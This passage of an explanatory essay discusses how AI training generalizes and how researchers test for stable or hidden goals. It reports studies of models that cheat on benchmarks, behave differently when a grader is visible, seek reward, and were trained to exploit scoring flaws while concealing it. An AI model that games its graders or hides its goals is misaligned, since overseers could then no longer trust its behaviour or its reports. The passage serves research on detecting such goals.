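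This reasoning applies to good traits too. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness, and the model improved on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also reduced cheating elsewhere. If honesty earns reward in every environment, varied training should make honesty generalize as well.

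### Stable goals

A tendency that spreads across environments might still depend on cues those environments share. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find to see how flawed tasks affect a model. The model cheated freely on benchmarks, but it behaved no worse than the regular model on tasks that didn't involve grading or hacking, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It did harmful things like this only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

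The model may have a stable goal of getting a high grade, which leaves it nothing to pursue when there is no grader. Or it may have only a habit triggered by signs of grading. A test could separate the two explanations by making it take extra effort to find out whether a grader is present. A model with the goal should sometimes make that effort, while one with only the habit should carry on as usual until it sees a sign of grading.

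Evidence that a model has a stable goal would not settle what the goal is. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several similar motives just as seriously. A model that wants a high reward now and one that wants to be preserved by training would both do what the grader rewards, but they might act differently after training. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the grader gap cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other aim.

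A goal also has to last. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave language models a goal and then exposed them to competing pressures over long tasks. The best model kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all the models, which are now old, drifted to some extent. Because the researchers wrote these goals into the prompt, the result shows that a model can stick to an instruction for a long time, which is different from acquiring a goal in training.

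Claims about hidden goals are best tested on models deliberately trained to have one. Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams found it. The fourth, which did not, could only chat with the model and had no access to its weights or training data. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a similar model so that others can test their own methods on it.

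These exercises show that people with enough access can detect a hidden goal, at least when colleagues planted it. Nobody has yet shown that a model acquired a stable hidden goal through ordinary training, so the claim that this happens still rests on argument. Repeated failures to find such a goal would count against the claim only if the same methods reliably found planted goals, including goals that a model had learned to hide from those methods.
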